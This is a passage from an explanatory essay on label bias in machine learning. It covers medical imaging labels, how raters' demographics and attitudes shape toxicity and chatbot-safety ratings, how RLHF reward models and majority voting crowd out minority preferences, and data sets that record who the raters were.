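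Biopsy labels exist only for lesions that worried a doctor. If doctors are slower to recognise cancer on dark skin, some of those cancers will be missing from a collection of biopsied lesions, just as infected patients whom nobody tested are missing from laboratory records.

### Which of these gaps come from labels?

Researchers have shown that labels are worse for one group in two cases. Both had a second, more reliable set of labels, either expert outlines or biopsies. Even in these cases, the worse labels explain only part of the gap in the model's performance between groups, or an unknown share of it.

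| Gap | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breast tumour outlines, younger and older women | Label bias shown, along with another cause | Machine-made outlines widen the gap, but it exists without them |
| Skin lesions, dark and light skin | Label bias shown in diagnosis by eye, suspected as a cause of the models' gap | Better labels and more examples arrived together |
| Chest X-rays, accuracy in patients over 80 | Label bias suspected | "No Finding" is less reliable for them, perhaps only because fewer are healthy |
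| Chest X-rays, underdiagnosis by race | Another cause shown for part, label bias suspected for the rest | Balancing the test sets shrinks the gaps, and radiologists' own errors remain untested |
| Chest X-rays, pneumothorax in women and men | Cause unknown, label bias possible | The gap depends on the test collection and survives removal of breast tissue |

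## How much do toxicity and safety ratings depend on who gives them?

When readers disagree about whether a comment is abusive, no test can settle the question the way a biopsy can show that a dermatologist misjudged a photograph. Companies that build moderation software therefore treat readers' judgments as the ground truth. They usually pay several people to rate each comment and then merge the ratings into one label.

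For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues hired 17,280 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". All five chose the same rating for only 15 percent of the comments. The researchers chose many comments that people were likely to dispute, so agreement on ordinary comments is probably higher.

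### What a majority vote discards

Suppose five raters judge three comments, and a majority vote decides each label:

| Ratings | Label | Share of raters who objected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmless | Harmless | 0% |
| 4 harmless, 1 toxic | Harmless | 20% |
| 3 harmless, 2 toxic | Harmless | 40% |

All three comments enter the training data as "harmless", and the labels don't show that anyone objected to the last two. If 20 percent of all raters object to a certain kind of comment, a model trained on the individual ratings will give such comments a score of about 0.20. But three or more of five randomly chosen raters will object only 6 percent of the time, so a model trained on majority votes will give a score of about 0.06. With 15 raters per comment, the score falls to about 0.004. Majority voting is useful if the objectors are making random mistakes. If they are a group that makes up a fifth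 of the pool, the vote removes the group's view, and hiring more raters from the same pool removes it more completely.

About 16 percent of Kumar's participants identified as LGBTQ+. If researchers randomly assign five participants from a pool like this to each comment, 42 percent of the comments will have no LGBTQ+ rater, and only 3 percent will have three or more.

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, compared individual raters' labels with the majority label in a collection of tweets that 1,481 people had rated as positive or negative. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. About a third of the raters had very low agreement with the majority label. The average kappa was 0.42 for white raters and 0.37 for Black raters. Differences by gender and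 political views were not statistically significant.

The racial difference is weak evidence about toxicity labels because it comes from sentiment ratings and is small compared with the spread within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26). The reported significance test also implies 2,390 observations, more than the number of raters, so the result may be less certain than it looks.

A model trained on merged labels can be confident about posts its raters disagreed on. In HateXplain, three people labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7 percent of the training posts. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a small language model on the majority labels. It matched the majority on 80 percent of the test posts where the raters had agreed and 58 percent of those where they hadn't. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because another three raters might have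 produced a different majority. But where the raters had split between hate speech and offensive, the model still gave its wrong answers an average probability of 71 percent.

### Which groups rate differently?

Kumar's team estimated how each trait changes the odds that a rater will call a comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other traits fixed. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

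| Rater | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.24 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.13 |
| Has seen toxic content aimed at others | Has not | 0.78 |

An odds ratio of 1.64 means that if someone who isn't LGBTQ+ would call 20 percent of comments toxic, an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ rater would call 29 percent toxic. Women and men did not differ significantly. These ratios describe how strict raters are overall. Religious and LGBTQ+ raters are both stricter than average, but they may object to different comments.

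Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, looked for larger rating differences on comments about the raters' own group. They took 25,500 comments from news sites, choosing a third because they mentioned African Americans and another third because they mentioned LGBTQ people. Each comment got five ratings from each of three pools of raters: one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool that was neither.

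The average differences were small. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool, so if the LGBTQ pool called 10 percent of comments toxic, the control pool would call about 9.6 percent toxic. The control pool's odds did not differ significantly from the African American pool's. The gap was wider for threats, where African American raters' odds were 1.4 times those of the control pool. The control pool was slightly more likely than the African American pool to see an insult.

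Overall averages can hide disagreements that go in opposite directions. For about 12 percent of comments, the control pool's average toxicity rating differed from the African American pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. The control and LGBTQ pools differed that much on about the same share of comments. In both comparisons, each pool was stricter about half the time. Of these disputed comments, 71 percent mentioned identity, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools' averages matched.

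This supports the idea that raters' identity matters most when a comment is about that identity, but we can't attribute all the disputed comments to identity. Averages of five ratings vary by chance, so two control pools would sometimes differ by a point too. Comments about race or sexuality may also divide any set of readers. The company that recruited the raters chose people who did well on a test with standard answers. The test avoided ambiguous comments about the two groups, but it may still have made the pools more alike.

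Researchers have run similar studies on chatbots. In *DICES Dataset* (2023), 123 people each read 350 chatbot conversations and judged whether the last reply was safe. Removing 19 raters for poor-quality work left 104 ratings per conversation, enough to compare groups on a single reply. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analyses a larger set of more than 100,000 rater-conversation pairs. In *Who and What?* (2026), Maurer, Linde and Lapesa summarise this research as finding differences between groups defined by several traits at once, particularly race and gender. The number of raters limits how far such findings generalise, however many conversations each person rates. The larger set, for example, includes only ten Indigenous raters, too few to represent the views of all Indigenous Americans.

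### African American English

Goyal and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google, gave higher scores to comments in African American English than to other comments. One explanation is that white raters misread the dialect and the model learned their mistakes. If so, Black raters should judge the same comments differently.

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 raters rate 15 posts. Five posts were in African American English, five contained vulgar words, and five expressed prejudice against Black people. Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English. In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, conservative raters found posts in African American English more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did.

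Attitudes also mattered more than race for the prejudiced posts. Black raters rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white raters rated them 3.59. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find the posts less offensive (r = −0.51), and these beliefs accounted for about a quarter of the variation between raters. This correlation is partly expected, because the scale measures whether people deny racial inequality, and someone who does will probably not object to a post that also denies it.

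Only about 80 of the 641 raters were Black, and they saw only five posts in dialect, so the study could have missed a modest difference. But if the result holds, recruiting more Black raters would not by itself correct labels that penalise the dialect. Knowing about the dialect changed raters' judgments in the 2019 experiment, so better instructions may help more than changing the pool's racial mix.

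Later detectors still disagree with the people a post is about. Suvarna and colleagues tested several in 2025, including OpenAI's moderation tool. On average, the detectors matched group members' labels on 63.6 percent of posts. About 40 percent of the posts were toxic, so a detector that labeled every post harmless would have scored about 60 percent.

### How much do group traits explain?

Even when groups differ in how they rate, knowing a rater's group may do little to predict that person's ratings. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) calculated how much of the variance in ratings is associated with raters' traits and how much with the text. Traits explained between 0.5 and 10.6 percent of the variance across ten data sets. The table shows four of these data sets.

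| Task | Raters' traits | Text | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| Social bias in posts | 3.1% | 72.7% | 24.2% |
| Toxicity (Sap and colleagues' data) | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% |
| Toxicity (Kumar and colleagues' data) | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |

The last two rows include both attitudes and demographic traits, so demographics alone would explain less. For comparison, demographics, attitudes and behaviour together explained 72 percent of the variance in how Americans said they voted in the 2012 presidential election.

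But a trait that explains very little variance can still change a label. Suppose a group makes up a tenth of the raters, and 60 percent of its members call a certain comment toxic, compared with 40 percent of everyone else. The share of variance that membership explains is

*q*(1 − *q*)*d*² / [*m*(1 − *m*)]

where *q* is the group's share of the raters, *d* is the difference between the two percentages, and *m* is the share of all raters who call the comment toxic. With *q* = 0.1, *d* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.42, membership explains 1.5 percent. Yet a majority of the group would label the comment toxic, and a majority of the others would label it harmless.

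Hu and Collier also assumed that a trait shifts a person's ratings by the same amount for every text. If women object more than men to slurs against women but not to other comments, most of that difference is counted in the last column, along with individual taste and carelessness.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of individual raters from other sources of variation in judgments of whether English and Spanish tweets were sexist. Six raters judged each tweet. The estimated variance was 33.7 for tweets, 5.5 for individual raters and 0.3 for language. This kind of model also assumes a fixed variance of π²/3, about 3.3, for random error. Tweets therefore account for 79 percent of the total, individual raters for 13 percent, language for 1 percent and random error for 8 percent. The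 13 percent is the variation between raters that remains after the model has allowed for their gender, age, ethnicity, education and region. The paper attributes 8 percent of the variance to demographics, but its own figures don't support this.

The same study shows how an analysis can exaggerate group effects. When the model treated every rating as independent, women were more likely than men to call a tweet sexist, and the difference was highly significant. When the model accounted for differences between individual raters and tweets, the difference between women and men was no longer significant. Ten women who each rate 100 tweets supply 1,000 ratings, but these come from only ten people, so one unusually strict rater can make the whole group look strict.

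Maurer and colleagues applied this correction to four data sets on offensive language. In two of them, no single trait of the raters had a reliable effect, although one data set's creators had earlier reported effects of age and gender. Combinations of a trait with a feature of the text did have effects. For example, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters'. The method is designed to shrink small, uncertain effects towards zero, so it may miss weak ones.

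Group effects may also depend on who happens to take part. Maurer and colleagues split the raters of one data set into two halves with similar backgrounds and found only about half of the effects in both. In another data set, Hindu raters seemed to judge comments with slang and misspellings more leniently, but those comments had gone to more Hindu raters by coincidence.

### Can a rater's group predict the rating?

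A difference between group averages doesn't show what each member of a group thinks. Assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) examined it in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using 5,002 of Kumar's raters. Their model learned each rater's habits from that person's ratings. They then added a component for each rater's gender, age, education or sexual orientation and compared it with one that assigned people to groups at random. The real groups gave no significant improvement. For women, the model scored 62.3 out of 100 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones.

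This test made it hard for group membership to help, because the model already had examples of each person's ratings. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) set a fairer test by predicting the ratings of people the model had never seen. They combined five data sets, including the chatbot conversations from DICES, with 2,614 raters in total. Giving the model a new rater's age, gender, race and education along with the text improved its predictions very little.

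For raters the model had seen, these four traits did help, but an identification number helped much more. The traits were useful mainly when nobody else had the same combination, so the model was probably using them to identify individual raters. All the raters in the study were in the United States, and traits might matter more across countries. The result conflicts with an earlier one by Fleisig and colleagues, who found that demographics improved predictions but identification numbers didn't. Orlikowski and colleagues suggested in 2023 that group membership should help more when the texts are about the groups, which may explain some of the conflict.

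Kumar's team found a similar pattern when they adjusted Perspective's cut-off for calling a comment toxic. Setting a separate cut-off for each demographic group had effects ranging from a 3 percent loss in accuracy to a 21 percent gain. Setting one for each person raised accuracy by 86 percent, from 0.37 to 0.68. This last gain is probably overstated, because the team seems to have chosen each cut-off using the same few comments it used to measure accuracy.

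### Careless raters and missing context

Some disagreement comes from people who click without reading. But raters' identification numbers help predict their later ratings, which is evidence that much of the disagreement does not come from random clicking. This evidence doesn't rule out lazy habits, such as always choosing the lowest score, because those are predictable too.

Muhumuza and colleagues looked for carelessness in another way. HateXplain's raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels. If people disagreed because some had misread a post, those who chose different labels should have highlighted different words. For each pair of raters on posts that split raters between hateful and offensive, the researchers divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number either had highlighted. The average was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for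 pairs who chose the same one. Most of these raters had evidently noticed the same words and judged them differently, though the data set doesn't record which groups they belonged to.

"Offensive" is also the middle category, so a rater can disagree with it by choosing either "hate speech" or "normal". This may be one reason why raters disagreed on 68 percent of the posts labelled offensive, compared with 51 percent of those labelled hateful and 36 percent of those labelled normal.

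Other disputes arise because raters see a post without the conversation around it. Suvarna and colleagues used a language model to generate a preceding comment and a reply for each post, then asked raters to judge the post again. With this added context, disagreement between group members and outsiders fell for posts about Asian and Black people but rose for posts about the other six groups.

Suvarna's insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 percent of posts partly by chance, because each side had only three raters per post. Suppose every rater, insider or outsider, has a 30 percent chance of finding a certain post toxic. The majority verdicts of three random insiders and three random outsiders will then differ 34 percent of the time.

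### Should the targeted group's rating count for more?

Fleisig and colleagues' two grounds for asking the people a comment targets become an argument for giving their ratings extra weight once we spell out the premises:

1. Abuse of a group harms its members more than it harms other people.
2. People who bear a harm should have more say over what counts as harmful.
3. Members are better than outsiders at recognising the harm.
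4. A majority vote in an ordinary pool gives members too little influence.

The claim about harm is plausible. A group's members suffer both when a platform leaves up abuse aimed at them and when it removes their own jokes or reclaimed slurs. Giving their ratings more weight would not always mean removing more comments. Among the comments on which Goyal's pools differed most, the control pool rated 7.2 percent as toxic, and the African American pool rated 4.5 percent as toxic.

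No study of ratings can settle whether the people who are harmed should have more say. Someone who thinks a platform should apply one public standard to everyone could accept the other three premises and still reject the conclusion.

How much more group members know than outsiders depends on the question. Suvarna and colleagues asked whether a post would be toxic to the group it was about. A member can consult their own reaction, while an outsider has to guess. If a platform instead asks whether a comment contains a swear word, there is nearly always a right answer, and members are no better placed to give it. Goyal's pools differed by a point or more on profanity for only 0.8 percent of comments, compared with 12 percent for toxicity, partly because few comments contained profanity. Some factual questions do require inside knowledge, such as whether a phrase is a coded threat.

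Majority voting can leave small groups with little influence over the labels, but some of the groups that people target are not small. Women were 52 percent of Kumar's participants, so the other participants would not routinely outvote them.

The most serious objection is still that members of a group disagree with one another. Sap's results suggest that two Black raters with different politics may disagree more than a Black and a white rater with the same politics. If a developer lets three group members vote instead of everyone, the new label will hide the views of the minority within the group, just as the old one hid the views of the group. It may also be unclear which group should decide. One post in Suvarna's collection tells women not to wear a hijab because it is a symbol of oppression. The researchers classed the target as Muslims, but women are also among their eight groups, and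 non-Muslim women might judge the post differently from Muslim men.

Belonging to a group is also different from having expertise. Goyal and colleagues used identity as a stand-in for expertise because trained experts are scarce and expensive. They cite a study in which ordinary raters were more likely than feminist and anti-racist activists to mislabel posts as racist or sexist, which suggests that training or experience helps. But experts have blind spots too. In another study they cite, a model trained on experts' labels flagged tweets associated with Black users as sexist nearly twice as often as those associated with white users.

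These objections weaken the case for treating a few group members' verdict as the new ground truth, but they don't defeat the argument when the question is how a comment affects that group. Developers could keep members' ratings alongside everyone else's, so later users can see the disagreement and decide how to weigh it.

Collecting those ratings burdens the raters, who must read abuse of people like themselves. Muhumuza and colleagues call for fair pay, clear warnings, voluntary participation and mental-health support. Goyal's team limited comments that Perspective scored as probably toxic to 30 percent of the total. This protected the raters but left fewer examples of the abuse on which their judgment matters most.

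## What does preference training do when groups of raters disagree?

Companies that build chatbots ask raters to compare answers, because they can't label every possible answer as right or wrong. They then use the comparisons to train a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When the raters disagree, their conflicting choices still shape the behaviour of a single model.

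### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model that can already answer questions writes two answers to a prompt, and a rater chooses the better one. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the other. In some early projects, raters used an eight-point scale to mark how strongly they preferred one answer, but the developers reduced each mark to a choice between the two answers before training.

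The developers then train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score *r*. They usually fit the scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will choose each half the time. It predicts that they will choose the higher-scoring answer 73 percent of the time if the scores differ by 1, and 95 percent of the time if the scores differ by 3. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula.

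Finally, the developers train the language model to write answers that score highly. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so the quantity to maximise is

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets its weight. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, does not use a separate reward model but gives the same result in the ideal case.

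The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that all raters share one set of scores and differ only by chance. If 66 percent of choices favour an answer, the formula treats every rater as if they would choose it 66 percent of the time. It also assumes that preferences fit on a single scale. A mixed group can prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, even when each member is consistent, and no set of scores can express that. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists some of what a single score has to combine, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the rater's own culture.

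### How a minority of 30 percent disappears

Suppose 70 percent of raters choose answer a over answer b nine times in ten, and the other 30 percent choose it one time in ten. The pooled rate is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The reward model fits this rate best when the gap between the two scores is ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66. Suppose also that the starting model gives the two answers equally often. If the trained model gives a with probability *p*, the quantity to maximise changes with *p* at the rate

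0.66 − β × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

This is zero when the odds of a are exp(0.66/β), which gives the following results:

| Penalty β | Trained model gives a | Trained model gives b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Raters chose b, the minority preference, in 34 percent of the comparisons, but at β = 0.1 the model gives it only about once in 760 answers.

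*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same formula and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The formula describes perfect training, and real training may stop well short of it. However, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) provides some evidence of the effect in practice, reporting that minority preferences collapsed in experiments with two small models, OPT-1.3B (2022) and Llama-2-7B (2023).

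A larger β preserves more of the minority's share, but it also keeps the model closer to its starting behaviour. If the starting model gave answer a only 1 percent of the time, training at β = 1 would raise this to just 2 percent, even though raters chose a in 66 percent of comparisons. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the penalty, because one setting controls both how varied the answers are and how closely they follow the starting model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising the average score, and argues that the penalty only limits the collapse. The formula supports the second account of where the pressure comes from because, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes, the best strategy without a penalty is always to give the top-scoring answer.

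### What the scores measure

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when there are more than two answers, a reward model trained on mixed raters ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

Suppose the scores predict that an answer will win half its comparisons on average, but raters chose it in 60 percent. Raising its score would then improve the fit, so training settles only when the predicted and actual averages match for every answer. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted average, the scores rank the answers in the same order as their Borda counts.

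The Borda count reflects how often people prefer an answer, but not always how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. To put numbers on this, suppose 80 percent of users value an answer that omits the grant at 0.1 and one that mentions it at 0. The other 20 percent can't afford college without the grant, so they value the answer that mentions it at 1 and the one that omits it at 0. On average, users value the answer that mentions the grant at 0.20 and the one that omits it at 0.08.

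If everyone chooses the answer they prefer, the answer that leaves out the grant wins 80 percent of the comparisons and gets the higher score. For an 80–20 split and β = 0.1, Slocum and colleagues calculate that the trained model would give the majority's answer 99.9999 percent of the time. This would spare the majority a minor inconvenience but keep low-income students from learning how to pay for college.

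A Borda count doesn't always favour the majority. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 0.60 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 0.70 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 0.20 |

A majority prefers A to each of the other two, yet B has the highest score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this as a failure of the rule. But B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 40 percent. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on combining preferences, describes the Borda count as favouring compromise answers over polarising ones, though critics say it also favours bland answers.

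B's win depends on how often C, an answer that nobody ranks first, is drawn for comparison. If C made up less than a fifth of the answers drawn, A would have the highest score. Language models often write many versions of the same answer, so the number of paraphrases in the data can affect which group's preferred answer scores highest.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely chosen score for each answer. Real reward models must score answers they have never seen, so changing one score also changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple model of this kind can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees on which is better.

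Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested real reward models trained on data from Anthropic, whose raters had judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The test prompts were designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 4 percent of the prompts, while a model trained on both halves did so for 25 percent. These raters differed in their instructions rather than their values, but the problem is the same in both cases because a reward model is trained on the choices without the reasons for them.

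### How far can the result fall short?

In the grant example, a developer who knew how much each answer was worth to each user would choose the better one. Comparisons alone can't always provide this information. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the possible loss as

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained model

where utility is the value of an answer to a user, on a scale from 0 to 1. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that users get half the average utility they could have had.

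They assume that each user has their own utilities and chooses a over b with probability σ(*k*(u_a − u_b)). The number *k* sets how closely choices follow utilities. At *k* = 5, a user chooses an answer with utility 1 over one with utility 0 about 99 percent of the time, but chooses one with utility 0.1 over one with utility 0 only 62 percent of the time. Inconsistent choices are useful here because they show that a preference is weak.

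The comparisons don't show enough. With *k* = 5, the answer that mentions the grant would win almost exactly half its comparisons, because the 80 percent choose less consistently, which offsets their greater number. If there are also many other answers that don't mention the grant, each worth the same to every user as the original one without it, then every pair of answers splits the raters about evenly, and the data look as if nobody cares which answer they get. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can find the answer that mentions the grant except by luck, even though it is worth 2.5 times as much on average as any other.

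Gölz and colleagues used a population of this kind to prove a limit for every training method that has one comparison per user. In the worst case, the distortion is at least

(*k*/2) × (1 + e^(−*k*)) / (1 − e^(−*k*))

This limit is 1.1 at *k* = 1, 2.5 at *k* = 5 and 5.0 at *k* = 10. Nash learning from human feedback reaches it exactly. RLHF does worse. Even without a drift penalty, its worst-case distortion is at least about *k* when *k* is large, roughly twice the limit. It is never more than the square of the limit, which is 6.4 at *k* = 5.

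If the model must also stay close to its starting point, there may be no useful guarantee on average utility. In another example from the same paper, nearly all users value answer c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Suppose one user in 5,000 values only b, *k* is 10, and almost every comparison in the data involves c. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b gets a higher score than a because the few users who value b choose it over c. If the starting model almost never writes c, the penalty for moving away from that model keeps c rare, and training moves the model from a to b. Average utility ends up near 0.0002, when it could have been about 0.1.

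This example depends on comparisons of answers that are very different from those the model usually writes. Developers try to avoid such a mismatch, and Lambert says it is important to collect comparisons of answers from the model being trained or a closely related one. Gölz and colleagues leave open how much doing so would improve the guarantee. All these figures are worst cases and don't estimate what users of real chatbots lose. Researchers still disagree about how worrying the figures are, and a 2026 follow-up cited by Halpern and colleagues has the subtitle "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

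Average utility is also only one standard for judging answers. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. One comparison per rater doesn't provide enough information to make that choice, because a population that is indifferent between two answers can produce the same data as one split between strong opposing preferences.

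### What optimisation adds to supervised training

A reward model is a supervised model, so it learns the pooled rate of 0.66 just as a diagnostic model learns the share of scans labelled "ill".

In the worked example about sign M, pooling let group A's correct labels outweigh group B's wrong ones. Pooling preference comparisons lets the majority's choices outweigh the minority's in the same way, because a reward model usually has no information about who made each comparison. But here the minority's choices may accurately report what those raters want.

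Other methods besides RLHF can turn a 66 percent majority into near certainty. A classifier with a cut-off of one half would pick answer a every time, but its score of 0.66 remains available, and anyone who sees it can move the cut-off. A chatbot's users, however, see only its answers. The developers can still consult the reward model, but its scores don't show whether 30 percent of raters strongly disagreed or everyone was slightly unsure.

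Optimisation can also magnify the reward model's mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that training moves a language model towards answers whose scores are too high, including kinds of answer that were rare in the comparison data. For example, if a reward model scores 100 equally good answers with normally distributed random errors, the highest score will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations too high. A classifier is less prone to this problem because it labels the cases it is given and doesn't search for high-scoring ones. If raters rarely compared the answers that matter to a small group, the scores for those answers may be especially unreliable.

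Optimisation does not always add to the majority's advantage. In the worked example, the trained model at β = 1 gives the two answers in the same proportions as the raters chose them. The minority can also lose much of its influence earlier. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they train the reward model. With five randomly chosen raters per pair, a would win 78 percent of these majority votes, compared with 66 percent of individual choices, and the gap between the scores would nearly double, from 0.66 to 1.27.

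When raters disagree because some made mistakes, favouring the majority is useful. Slocum and colleagues found that standard DPO did best on easy and moderately hard mathematics problems, where the most likely answer is often right. A version that kept more variety solved more hard problems when many attempts were allowed.

### When one answer has to serve everyone

Giving the minority's answer a share of the output is not always better, even when the minority isn't mistaken. The next table shows how often users would get the answer they would have chosen, given the two groups from the worked example.

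| What the model does | Majority | Minority | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives a | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| Gives a 66% of the time, at random | 63% | 37% | 55% |
| Gives a to the majority and b to the minority | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If the model can't tell who is asking, and a bad answer harms everyone about equally, always giving answer a satisfies the most people. The minority gets an answer it doesn't prefer, but this isn't a training error. A developer may have to choose one answer for everyone when setting a default tone for new users, or when deciding which dangerous requests a chatbot must refuse, since refusing only two thirds of them would protect nobody. Someone who prioritizes the worst-off could agree about what the data show and still prefer the second row as fairer.

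The grant example is different because the harms are so unequal. A single answer for everyone should mention the grant, since leaving it out lowers average utility and is also unfair.

Often a model doesn't need to give everyone the same answer. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give the example of two equally large groups who want opposite answers. Any policy that treats everyone alike achieves an average utility of one half, while a policy that gives each group its preferred answer achieves 1. The usual measure of distortion misses this loss because it compares the trained model only with the best policy that treats everyone alike. Many chatbots already store instructions and memories from each user, which give them some of the information they would need to tailor their answers. Researchers have also begun to train separate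 scores for different groups, as in *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026). Even a chatbot that knows nothing about its user can mention the grant in one sentence and spend the rest of the answer on what most applicants want to read.

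## Whose preferences do language models learn?

A reward model mostly learns the choices that are most common in its data, so what it learns depends on whom a company hires as raters. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT (2022), a forerunner of ChatGPT, reported that about 40 contractors had supplied the model's training data. Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American, and about three quarters were under 35.

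Anthropic published comparisons from its early work as a data set called HH-RLHF. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) count 115 raters and note that Anthropic did not balance them by age, gender or ethnicity. Only one person rated each prompt, and the data set doesn't identify the rater, so nobody can use it to compare groups of raters.

Later data sets often come with even less information. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of reward models, found little documentation of who rates most preference data. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also lists the choice of raters among the details that developers often leave undocumented. For most preference data, the public therefore doesn't know the raters' nationality, age or politics. To find out whose preferences count, researchers have had to collect their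 own data and test reward models that anyone can download.

### Data sets that record who chose what

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models in late 2023. Participants wrote their own prompts, saw up to four answers and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They also described their backgrounds and values. The sample includes a group of about 300 people in the United States and another of about 300 in Britain, both chosen to resemble the census. The sample still overrepresents white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English.

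The models' popularity varied by region. Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. But the ranking also varied a great deal between random samples of 100 people, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a few people choose one model for everyone. They drew groups of up to 100 Americans, selected the model each group rated highest, and checked how other participants had rated it. When only men chose, other people tended to get a model they liked less. When only white people chose, the average rating was slightly higher overall than with a representative group, but non-white people were worse off. No model pleased everyone, and even the most popular one was American participants' first choice only 45 percent of the time when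 it appeared among the opening answers.

For a larger survey, Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov recruit 15,000 people to match the populations of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose between four answers to 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice. Most prompts offered a choice between traditional and secular values, or between security and self-expression. Participants in every country varied widely on both scales, with most near the middle.

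The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts in English, and a judge based on GPT-4o scored the answers on the two scales. Nearly all the models favoured secular values and self-expression. Only 41 percent of participants matched or exceeded the lowest model score on each scale. That figure is rough, because each participant's scores depend on only about 14 choices and some of the variation between people is due to chance. But chance can't explain why all 21 models fell on the same side of the average person.

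The same team released Community Alignment, a data set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same answers.

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 countries with about 500,000 comparisons, but no human made them. Language models wrote the prompts and answers to fit how 100 people in each country had answered a survey of values. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) uses 23,404 human raters in Britain and the United States. It divides them into 22 groups by country, age, ethnicity and politics to compare their views of 28 models.

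### Which groups do reward models agree with?

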